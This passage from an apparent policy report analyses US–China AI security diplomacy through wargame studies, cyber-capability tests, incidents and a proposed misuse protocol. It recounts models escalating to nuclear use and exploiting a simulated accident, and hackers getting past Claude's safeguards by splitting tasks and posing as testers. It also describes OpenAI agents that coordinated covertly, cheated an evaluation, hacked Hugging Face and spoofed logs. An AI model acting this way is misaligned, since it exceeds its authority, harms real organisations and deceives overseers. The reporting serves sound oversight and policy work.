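Some teams let junior commanders launch nuclear weapons on their own, or planned to automate the launch, so that a cyberattack could not stop them from retaliating. One team ordered its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons if an attack on the command network succeeded. Under such an order, a cyberattack intended only to prevent a nuclear launch could trigger one.

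The game is the best evidence available on how people might react to these weapons, because it was large and used random assignment. But it had no real stakes, and no opponent responded to the teams' plans. The cyber weapon was also far better than any a country is likely to have against a well-designed nuclear network, and the two sides were equals, unlike the United States and China. The overconfidence seems to be the result most relevant to AI, since a government that believes its AI agents can disable a rival's missiles may take risks it would otherwise avoid.

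*Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games about AI that the Washington think tank CSIS ran in early 2023 with players who had at least ten years of experience in national security. CSIS randomly varied how much the players knew about a rival's use of AI across its security services, and this had no observable effect on their strategy. But the games took place before AI agents could run most of an intrusion, so players today might react differently.

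### What language models did

In a 2024 study, Rivera and colleagues put five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in control of imaginary countries. The models could negotiate trade deals, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons, and another model described the consequences. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all five models escalated at first, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, but most of the models occasionally chose extreme violence or nuclear weapons. In 2025, Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 newer models.

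That design shows how models behave but not whether people would behave any better. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) therefore compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional US–China crisis. The two groups agreed on much, but *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports that the models were significantly more aggressive and reacted strongly to changes in how the researchers described the crisis. The models also took little account of differences between opponents.

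#### Payne's nuclear crises

Payne studied how models behave over a long crisis, in which each side can learn from the other's past actions. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear superpowers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both players moved at the same time, and their options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

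At least one side made nuclear threats or gestures in every game. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons or went further in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering, even when it was losing. When a player took a nuclear step, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

GPT-5.2 was so restrained in games without a deadline that it lost all of them. In games with a deadline, it won 75% and crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in every game. Payne concludes that a model that seems safe in one setting may be dangerous in another. He acknowledges that the games with deadlines used different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

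In Payne's games, the program sometimes simulated an accident by replacing a player's action with a more aggressive one and telling only that player. This happened at least once in 86% of games. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident had escalated a lesser nuclear move. Some models tried to exploit their accidents. GPT-5.2 wrote that one had opened "a 'madman' window", because the opponent might now believe it was willing to escalate unpredictably. A model advising a real government after an accident might recommend keeping the other side frightened instead of explaining what had happened.

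#### What the games can show

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that games between models are evidence about models, not about how people behave in a crisis. They are not surprised that the models escalate, because models learn from published writing on nuclear strategy, which covers threats and resolve far more than backing down. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, and voice much of their doubt only in private meetings. This explanation is plausible, but Payne did not test it.

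*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) states that its main aim is not to show that models behave like human leaders or states. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) compares models with human participants in a simulated US–China crisis over Taiwan, where the American side's options include disruptive cyber operations. For economic measures in the first round, the human choice was sanctions on members of the Chinese Communist Party, while the models' choices ranged from the same sanctions to a 50% cut in exports of semiconductor technology. This comparison can show where a model differs from the study's participants, but they may not be typical of a real cabinet.

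*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tests whether changing only the language of the instructions changes the decisions of nine models in an imaginary dispute over a resource. Several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the researchers presented the decision as a move in an academic game. A refusal therefore doesn't reliably predict what a model will recommend when someone words the request differently. However, only one country in this game has nuclear weapons, and it wins by using them, so a model that launches does not risk retaliation as an American or Chinese president would.

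The tests are also getting broader. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) covers arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons as well as escalation. This matters because officials may ask a model how to calm a crisis as well as whether to attack. Before relying on a model, they would need to test that particular model with their own instructions, in every language they plan to use, and with and without a deadline.

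## AI-run attacks and stronger models, 2025 to 2026

In September 2025 hackers used an AI model to do most of the work in a spying operation against about 30 organisations. AI agents later hacked a real company without being told to, and by November 2026 a newer model could break into a well-secured test network from start to finish without human help. Washington and Beijing therefore had real cases to discuss in 2026, though the earliest was an American company's accusation against China.

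### A spying operation run mostly by a model

Anthropic noticed a cyber espionage campaign in mid-September 2025 and described it two months later in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The report attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful break-ins.

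The hackers used Claude Code, a tool that lets Anthropic's Claude models write and run software. They built a program around it that split each attack into small technical jobs and gave these to several copies of the model, so that each job looked harmless by itself. They also told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Claude then mapped the targets' networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. Most of the hacking tools it used were freely available.

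People chose the targets and approved important steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to a break-in, and which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. Anthropic estimated from the pace and volume of requests that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

A model gave most of the commands in this operation, but a human authorised every major step. A rule like Sisson's, that only humans may start an AI-enabled attack on important systems, would therefore not have stopped it.

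The hackers' heavy, sustained use of Claude eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Over the next ten days, the company banned their accounts, warned victims and worked with the authorities. The hackers also had to check Claude's output, because it reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries.

Anthropic attributed the attack to China with "high confidence", according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), but its report does not explain the evidence. The report also names no victims and omits the technical traces, such as network addresses, that would let other defenders look for the same group. Some outside security researchers criticised that omission. Anthropic also had a commercial interest, since it recommended that defenders use AI and cited its own use of Claude in the investigation. Chinese officials did not accept the accusation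 and repeated that their government opposes hacking.

The account of what the model did is more convincing than the account of who was behind it. Anthropic could see the model's work in its own records, but those records would not necessarily show who employed the people giving the instructions. They also don't establish whether China broke its 2015 promise. Claude searched one technology company's systems for proprietary information, which would break the promise if the Chinese state meant to pass that information to Chinese firms, but nobody has shown publicly where it went.

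### Why Mythos Preview alarmed governments and banks

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company did not release it broadly. RTÉ's *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks* reports that Anthropic was concerned the model could expose previously unknown flaws. bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic's Mythos AI model triggers crisis meetings among top global officials* (2026) reports that it could find and exploit weaknesses in major banking systems, operating systems and web browsers.

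The same day, Bessent and Jerome Powell, the chair of the US Federal Reserve, met the heads of large American banks at the Treasury. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) cites people familiar with the meeting, who said it was meant to ensure that the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were protecting their systems. A week later, Mythos dominated the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, which most policymakers had expected to be about the conflict in the Middle East. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, called it "a very serious challenge for all of us", according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026).

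Banks had particular reason to worry because they depend on one another and run much of the same software. An unknown flaw in an operating system they share could expose many of them at once, and customers who could not reach their money at one bank might rush to withdraw it from others. Chinese banks face the same danger. Bessent spent part of April warning bankers about an American model, and in May he announced the protocol against misuse.

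Holding back one model could not remove the danger for long, because within weeks OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well in British tests. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the testers saw these hacking abilities as a by-product of general progress in coding, reasoning and working independently. Improving a model for ordinary programming may therefore also make it better at hacking.

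### The British tests, April to December 2026

The most useful public measurements of models' hacking abilities come from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that has tracked them since 2023. Some of its tests are short puzzles in which a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert puzzles, none of which any model could solve before April 2025. But a real attacker has to combine many such steps across a network, so the institute also built simulated company networks, known as cyber ranges.

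One of these, called *The Last Ones*, takes 32 steps to complete, from exploring the network to controlling all of it. The institute estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. It did so in three of its ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* cautions that the network had no active defenders and lacked many of the security tools that companies use. The test also did not penalize the model for actions that would normally set off an alarm. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model failed to finish a second test range that included industrial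 equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office computers, so the failure reveals little about its ability to attack a factory or power station.

A newer version of Mythos later completed every range the institute had at the time. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* also reports that the institute estimated in November 2025 that hacking ability was doubling every eight months, then revised this to every 4.7 months by February 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than even the faster estimate predicted.

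The institute had meanwhile spent five months building *Zero Energy*, a harder range, with the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The builders followed many standard recommendations for cyber defence and did not deliberately leave a way into the network.

| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Results published | April 2026 | 1 December 2026 |
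| Target | Small, weakly defended company network | Hardened company network |
| Route for the attacker | Built in | None planted |
| Result | Claude Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 attempts | GPT-6.2 Astra finished 12 of 12 attempts |
| Active defenders | None | None |
| Model's cyber safeguards | Not stated | Off |
| Other advantage | No penalty for setting off alarms | A setup error gave the model a head start |

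The earlier GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every time. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168 of computing. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier ranges. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

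Testing a model with its safeguards off is a sensible way to find out what it can do, but it does not show what a customer could get the public version to do. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) acknowledges this limitation. It matters less when the attacker is a government, because a state with its own frontier model can train it without safeguards, and a state that steals a model may be able to remove them.

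The absence of defenders and the setup error are bigger limitations. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly warns against concluding that anyone could now use the public model to break into a real company. A security team that noticed the intrusion after an hour might have stopped a run that needed 15 hours. An accident provided evidence of what happens on a defended network.

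### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its AI agents' hacking ability in an evaluation called ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they found a way to communicate and broke into Hugging Face together. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to OpenAI's offices for six days to investigate what the agents had done and why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate the hack, which lasted several days.

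About 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that they found a general way of cheating on the evaluation within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that there were more than 70,000 messages and that about 700 agents joined the attack. The agents that joined apparently wanted to learn how the scoring program worked, not to damage Hugging Face or steal from its customers.

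Unlike the British tests, the attack took place on a real company's network, with a security team that could respond. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says that an AI agent system carried out the entire intrusion. The agents reached a limited set of internal data and several service credentials. Hugging Face detected the attack and analysed it largely with its own AI. The defenders stopped the agents only after the agents had got into part of the company's main infrastructure.

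OpenAI publicly admitted on 21 July that its models were responsible, as Fatimah (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. Accounts differ on when the company found out. OpenAI said that its security team had discovered the unusual activity and that it and Hugging Face then got in touch, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*. Reuters reported that OpenAI noticed only well after Hugging Face had contained the attack and someone had alerted the FBI. Paganini (2026), summarising that report in *Reuters*, says that the agents had operated for more than a week before OpenAI realised what was happening. Both accounts could be partly true if OpenAI's team spotted the activity without help, but late.

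No government or criminal ordered this attack, so it is a good example of when to use the incident channel. If the victim had been Chinese, Washington would have had no secret operation to protect by staying silent. OpenAI would have had a reason to help, because Chinese investigators might otherwise have treated the attack by its AI agents as American spying.

If Reuters is right, the US government could not have warned anyone during the attack, because the company running the agents did not yet know about it and the victim found out first. A channel used only for warnings from the country where an attack began would have gone unused for days, so the victim's government would also need to be able to ask whether the other side recognised the attack.

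Even then, the answer might take time to check. The agents had tried to tamper with logs, and noze reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed. An American official who told Beijing that the attack was an accident would have relied on records that the agents had partly falsified. An early message could reasonably have said only that an American company's test seemed to be involved, with details to follow.

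Like OpenAI's models, models from Google, Anthropic and Meta reached real systems during security tests that summer, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords or keys.

The AI Security Institute also had an accident. Its *Updates on AISI's work* lists a report on a routine test in which agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". A later study by the institute examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software or services that others rely on). This case would be harder to explain to a foreign government than OpenAI's, because the test was run by a state body that works with an intelligence agency, and Beijing might well suspect that someone had ordered the agents' actions.

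### How long access controls can help

Anthropic caught the hackers in 2025 because every request they made passed through its systems. If they had run an open-weight model on their own machines, its developer would have had no requests to examine or accounts to ban, and the roughly 30 targets might never have received a warning.

Open-weight models are several months behind the best closed models at hacking. Epoch AI, a research group, put the gap at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). In summer 2026, the AI Security Institute found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. In its 2025 tests, the gap had been six to ten months. The institute and its American counterpart also tested Kimi K3, another Chinese model, and found it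 behind the leading American closed models.

With a lag of this length, controls on access to the best closed models can delay the spread of their capabilities for only a limited time. Mythos Preview was announced in April 2026, so an open-weight equivalent would have been due in October or November. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so an open-weight equivalent would be due in May or June 2027. These dates are rough. The institute warned that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will match the sudden improvement that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A developer might also decide not to publish a model that had become too dangerous, which would widen the gap.

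Criminals do not need the best model to carry out attacks with AI. In September 2026, cyberattacks had not increased on a scale comparable to the record number of security fixes that software makers were issuing. Two months later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency attributed the lower cost of attacking largely to easily obtained hacking programs used with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers sell unauthorised access to models over the internet, so criminals can also get around controls on closed models.

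The NCSC added that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that their tools gave them no new abilities. So far, AI seems to have made ordinary attacks cheaper, faster and more persistent without giving criminals the skills of a state. Companies could use the time gained from access controls to install security updates and protect their passwords, which would block many of these attacks whichever model the attacker had.

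But defenders may not use the time well. Dave Chismon, a senior technical official at the NCSC, argued in September that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders. A hacker whose agent crashes a victim's computer loses little, while a hospital that lets an agent change its network risks shutting itself down. Chismon expected attacks to grow as automated defences struggled to keep up.

For Washington, the lag means that a criminal whom every American developer had refused could still download a Chinese model that was half a year behind. China has its own reason for concern, since the strongest hacking models are American. Its top intelligence official has also warned about the effect of frontier AI on cyber operations. (The practices that officials and experts proposed in response belong to the story of the Beijing summit.)

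### Weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. A software update that corrects a programming mistake would therefore not remove them, and users have to replace the affected cryptography.

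The companies said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards for *post-quantum cryptography*, designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. Most organisations have not yet switched to these standards. Both companies planned to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had originally intended.

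The companies withheld nearly everything that would help someone repeat the discovery. The statement does not name the affected algorithms, and the companies said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They also restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

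The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. On 2 December three American agencies, including the NSA, said publicly that AI companies had reported the discoveries. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", while the NSA urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. In *What the NSA’s Post-Quantum Encryption Warning Really Means*, the cyber policy scholar Adam Segal cautions that many people read more into these warnings than the agencies had said. He considers the coordination between the AI companies and the government a good sign.

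The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that the United States had briefed the British agency on the discovery. Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026) says British officials confirmed that it affected cryptography now in use and, like the Americans, saw no immediate threat. Some American companies also received information. Tsai quotes Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, who wrote, "Yes, we were briefed on something."

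No public source shows that the companies, Washington or London informed China before the public announcements. The joint statement mentions notifying only the US government. A summary published the next day on a Chinese business news site, 吕 (2026), *OpenAI与Anthropic就密码学领域最新进展发表联合声明*, also mentions notice to the US government and none to Beijing. China may still have been warned privately, since governments do not always announce such contacts.

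Washington had a strong security reason not to share the details. The NSA advisory says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read once they have the means. If Washington told Beijing which algorithms were weak, Chinese intelligence would know where to look for a way into American communications, including those it had already recorded. American intelligence might also want to use the weaknesses against China. An agreement to report accidents would not settle whether to share a discovery like this one, because no system had malfunctioned and nobody had attacked anyone.

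Withholding what the models found also has drawbacks. Chinese officials now know that the United States had secret knowledge about cryptography in current use, and they may suspect that the NSA exploited it before the announcement. The public warning reduces the practical harm, because a Chinese bank can adopt post-quantum cryptography without knowing what the models found. But the bank has to decide which systems to replace first without knowing which are the most exposed.

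## The Beijing summit and a protocol against misuse, May to August 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing between 13 and 15 May 2026, but "nothing was signed", according to The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails*. Bessent announced a best-practice protocol that had not yet been written, and a few days later the Chinese government confirmed only that the two sides would hold talks.

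### What each side announced

Bessent recorded his interview in Beijing during the summit, and it aired on 14 May. He said the two countries "are going to start talking" and "are going to set up a protocol" (CNBC transcript, 2026). Trump was vaguer on the flight home the next day. He told reporters that he and Xi had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails" (Senate Democrats' transcript, *President Trump Speaks to Reporters On Board Air Force One*, 2026). When a reporter asked whether that meant biological, nuclear and cyber risks, he answered, "Could be."

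The White House's published list of the summit's results included 200 Boeing aircraft, new boards for trade and investment, and renewed access to the Chinese market for American beef, but nothing about AI.

Beijing confirmed on 19 May that the leaders had "agreed to launch government-to-government dialogue on AI". Guo Jiakun said this at a press briefing in reply to a question from state television, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on May 19, 2026* (2026). He did not mention a protocol, misuse or non-state actors. The same day Bessent told Reuters that the AI protocol was one of the summit's most important achievements, but that its contents would be negotiated later. He expected consultations to begin within four to eight weeks, according to News Times' *US not in a hurry to extend China trade truce* (2026).

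Beijing had promised a meeting, but not the document Bessent had promised. Bessent's announcement covered only misuse, whereas American media had reported a broader agenda before the summit. The Wire China lists three topics: unexpected behaviour by AI systems, autonomous weapons, and misuse of open-source tools by non-state actors. Four months later, Stan (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi already talked AI guardrails once this year* that the May summit had produced a discussion of shared safety standards but no agreement.

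### Why Washington wanted a protocol

Bessent's stated reason was to keep powerful models away from criminals and terrorists. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview five weeks earlier, and Lawder reported for Reuters that officials feared such groups would use it to disrupt markets and the global financial system. The Treasury was already helping the 11 largest American banks fix weaknesses in their software, and planned to share what it learned with smaller banks.

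He also said openly that the United States aimed to keep its lead and shape other countries' rules. He told CNBC that the United States could have these discussions "because we are in the lead", and he doubted they would be the same if China were as far ahead. Washington, he said, would put "U.S. values" into the practices and then "roll those out to the world".

Other explanations for Bessent's focus on non-state actors are inferences. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) suggests that he chose it because it gave both governments a common enemy and avoided their own military rivalry. Trump's remarks on the plane make this plausible, as they show why a protocol on state hacking would have been much harder to announce that week. He said he had raised Chinese cyberattacks with Xi, who answered by bringing up American ones, and he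 summed up the exchange as "what they do, we do too". When a reporter then asked about Chinese code hidden in American infrastructure, Trump replied that the United States was "doing things to them" as well.

Chinese state media and commentators instead argued that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the AI race, according to Asia Times. Some evidence suggests the gap was small. The Fudan analysts cite a Stanford report that put the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March on Arena, a ranking in which people compare models' answers. But that was before Mythos Preview, and a ranking based on ordinary answers is a poor measure of hacking ability. The theory also doesn't explain why Bessent became interested just after an American company had pulled further ahead.

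### Why Beijing agreed to talk

Chinese officials publicly spoke of shared responsibility. Guo said that the two "leading AI powers" needed to work together on developing and governing the technology. Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, had said before the summit that the two countries should "check brakes before setting off", according to AI Safety in China. Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026) reported that another spokesperson, Mao Ning, said in June that AI was not the exclusive domain of major countries. Officials gave no more specific motive, so any further explanation of China's motives comes from analysts.

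Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, writing in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, thinks Beijing felt exposed. Chinese officials first treated Mythos Preview as American hype or a pretext for denying technology to China. They then began to worry that American companies would develop powerful hacking tools and withhold them from Chinese users, while Chinese telecoms, infrastructure and logistics remained open to attack. Lee thinks this gives Beijing a real incentive to support a protocol on misuse, cyberattack escalation and crisis communication.

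Events supported that worry. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. According to Brookings, this scheme, Project Glasswing, had grown by July to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. On 12 June the US government ordered the company to restrict foreign access to Mythos and Fable 5, a safeguarded version that Anthropic had released three days earlier. Washington later lifted the order for Fable 5 but kept the more capable Mythos 5 restricted to approved American users.

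A protocol against misuse would address only part of this concern. It might keep American models from a criminal gang planning to attack a Chinese port, but it would not stop the US government from using the same models against the port. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, wrote in the DigiChina forum that Washington should at least consider letting China use such tools for defence. He concedes that the idea is "politically radioactive" in the United States, and the Brookings paper recommends keeping it off the agenda.

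Regime security, meaning the Communist Party's hold on power, is a likely motive, though no official has stated it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) lists it among the priorities that Chinese leaders have to reconcile in governing AI. Beijing watches closely for online dissent and financial panic, which gives it reason to keep strong models away from unknown users. But the same motive could make it wary of detailed talks, because its methods for monitoring users are sensitive.

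Talks with Washington also offered China the status of an equal. The Fudan analysts read Bessent's phrase "two A.I. superpowers" as the first public American admission that China was a peer. That reading is generous, because he also called the Chinese "substantially behind us", but it suggests that recognition matters to Chinese experts. The analysts also call chips the most "readily verifiable test" of sincerity in the AI talks, which suggests that some in China hoped the dialogue would help loosen export controls.

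### An illustrative example

These motives don't show whether either country would adopt safeguards. The following numbers are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose that a country loses 3 by adopting safeguards against misuse, through spending, delays and lost sales. The safeguards prevent harm worth 2 to that country and 2 to its rival, because criminals attack both. If both countries adopt them, each receives 2 from its own safeguards and 2 from its rival's, for a net gain of 1 after subtracting the 3. If only one does, it has a net loss of 1 and the other gains 2.

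| | Safeguards bring the country itself 2 | Safeguards bring the country itself 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries act | Each gains 1 | Each gains 3 |
| Only one acts | It loses 1, the other gains 2 | It gains 1, the other gains 2 |
| Neither acts | Each gains 0 | Each gains 0 |

When a country's own benefit is 2, each government does better by holding back, whatever the other does. A country that holds back gains 2 instead of 1 if its rival acts, and gets 0 instead of losing 1 if its rival does nothing. Both therefore hold back and get nothing, although each would have gained 1 if both had acted. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The usual way out is an agreement that each side can check, or a long relationship in which a country that cheats now loses cooperation later.

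If a country gets a benefit of 4 from its own action, acting leaves it better off by 1 whatever its rival does. The two governments then don't need a bargain. They only need to know which safeguards work, and they can learn that from each other.

The result changes again if governments care about their relative position. Suppose each government subtracts from its own gain a share *w* of its rival's gain. When a country acts, it gains 4 − 3 = 1 and its rival gains 2, so it values acting at 1 − 2*w*, which is positive only if *w* is below one half. A government with *w* above one half will refuse to act alone, even though the safeguards would leave it better off in absolute terms.

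At *w* = 0.75, for instance, each government scores 3 − 0.75 × 3 = 0.75 if both act and 0 if neither does, so both prefer mutual action to mutual inaction. But a government that holds back while the other acts scores 2 − 0.75 × 1 = 1.25, so they again face a prisoner's dilemma and need an enforceable deal. At *w* = 1, a government cares only about the gap between the two countries and gains nothing from even a perfectly reliable deal.

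Bessent's and Trump's remarks about the lead suggest that *w* is well above zero for AI in general. It may be much lower for terrorism, since a biological attack in Shanghai would not make Americans safer. The example also treats each country as a single decision-maker, but the developer pays most of the cost of safeguards while the public gets most of the protection. A government may therefore have to impose safeguards on its own companies even when the safeguards clearly benefit the country.

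This affects how ambitious the talks should be. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment favours "parallel" action, in which neither side makes its safeguards conditional on the other's, as do the Brookings authors. Parallel action suits practices that mostly protect the country adopting them, but it is likely to disappoint for practices that mostly protect the rival.

### What the practices could contain

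Neither government published a list of practices in May. Developers' existing methods and experts' proposals suggest six that would fit Bessent's purpose. These six differ a good deal in how much each side would have to reveal.

**Security for model weights.** A model's weights are its trained parameters, stored in a file that a thief could copy. A developer can keep the file on a few machines, require two people to approve any copy, and limit how fast data can leave the building so that someone has time to notice a theft. These measures mainly protect the company and country that pay for them, so they resemble the example where the own benefit is 4. Washington and Beijing could agree on general standards, but neither would describe its actual defences, because each suspects that the other's spies are among the most likely thieves.

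**Customer checks.** Before giving a customer access to a model's strongest hacking or biology features, a company can verify who the customer is and why they need them. Project Glasswing is a strict version of this. American and Chinese companies could also exchange the names of suspicious customers, but this would reveal whom each government was watching. Checks are also politically awkward because they can keep out Chinese companies along with criminals. Shortly before the summit, the White House accused mainly Chinese actors of running "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, which means training their own models on the American models' answers.

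**Testing before release.** Singer wants the two governments to start with pre-release testing, by sharing ways of organising "red teams", the testers who try to make a model misbehave. He would not have them share the specific prompts that get a model to disclose sensitive data, or specialist biological knowledge that could itself increase the danger. He also notes that models, unlike cars after a crash test, keep changing after release as developers update them and users discover new abilities, so testing would have to continue.

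American work on nuclear risks shows that testers can share a method without sharing secrets. Since April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for American nuclear warheads, has tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting. The tests remain secret, but according to the Asia Society, the NNSA and Anthropic also developed software to recognise dangerous nuclear questions, and an industry group is passing the method on to other developers.

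**Misuse monitoring.** A company that runs a model on its own computers can scan requests for signs of an attack, have staff investigate, and close accounts, as Anthropic did with the hackers it caught in 2025. The two sides could compare the kinds of abuse they see. Sharing exact detection rules is more sensitive, because anyone who knows the rules can evade them. The two sides would also have to agree on what counts as misuse. China's main AI regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, also polices online speech, and its head is a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department. American officials are unlikely to want to help it find critics of the Chinese government, so the protocol would need to be limited to a short list of harms, such as hacking and biological weapons.

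After stopping an attack, a developer can send others a threat report on the tools, network addresses and techniques the attackers used. Such reports mostly help the people who receive them, so each side would want something in return. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, one of the experts whose views appeared in AI Safety in China, makes reciprocity a condition for exchanges on incidents and testing. Sharing is harder when the attacker works for the government receiving the report. If Anthropic had sent Beijing everything it knew in September 2025, it might have told the hackers' employers how it had caught them. Limiting reports to attacks by criminals would help only when it was fairly certain who was responsible.

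**Rules for open-weight release** would have to apply before a model is published. A developer could test the model with its safeguards removed, since users can remove them, and then delay publication until software makers had fixed the weaknesses the model could exploit. If the danger was too great, the developer could keep the weights private. In his May interview with Reuters, Bessent named both Mythos and DeepSeek's tools as things to keep from non-state actors, although DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download.

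Rules on open-weight models would mostly burden Chinese developers. Researchers at Brookings warn that Beijing would see American pressure for such rules as a way to hold back its companies. They suggest joint research instead, because nobody has found a reliable way to keep safeguards in a model that users can modify. Beijing may also act for its own reasons. In July its officials were discussing limits on foreign access to the most capable Chinese models, according to Quartz (2026). Such limits would be the kind of parallel action Sheehan recommends, even if their main purpose was not to prevent misuse abroad.

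| Practice | What the two sides could share | What they would probably keep secret |
|---|---|---|
| Security for weights | General standards | Details and known gaps of their defences |
| Customer checks | Ways to verify identity and purpose | Names of customers and suspects |
| Testing before release | How to organise and repeat tests | Dangerous prompts, biological data, classified thresholds |
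| Misuse monitoring | Types of abuse they have seen | Detection rules and private conversations |
| Threat reports | Criminals' tools and methods | Intelligence sources and evidence about state hackers |
| Open-weight rules | Criteria for delaying a release | Results for unreleased models |

The subject also affects how much they can say. The Asia Society considers nuclear, biological and chemical misuse the most promising place to start, since neither government wants such abilities to spread. It considers hacking much more sensitive because of Chinese operations against American infrastructure and the theft of American technology. This is sound advice, but hacking was what had first alarmed Washington, and a protocol that began with the easier subjects would delay help for the banks.

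### Objections to the talks

American doubts about the talks did not follow party lines. Semafor quoted Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, who was not sure that China was "a trustworthy partner" and thought the exchange would probably involve intellectual property theft. James Lankford, a Republican senator, supported the administration's approach. Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, was open to it but wanted to see details first.

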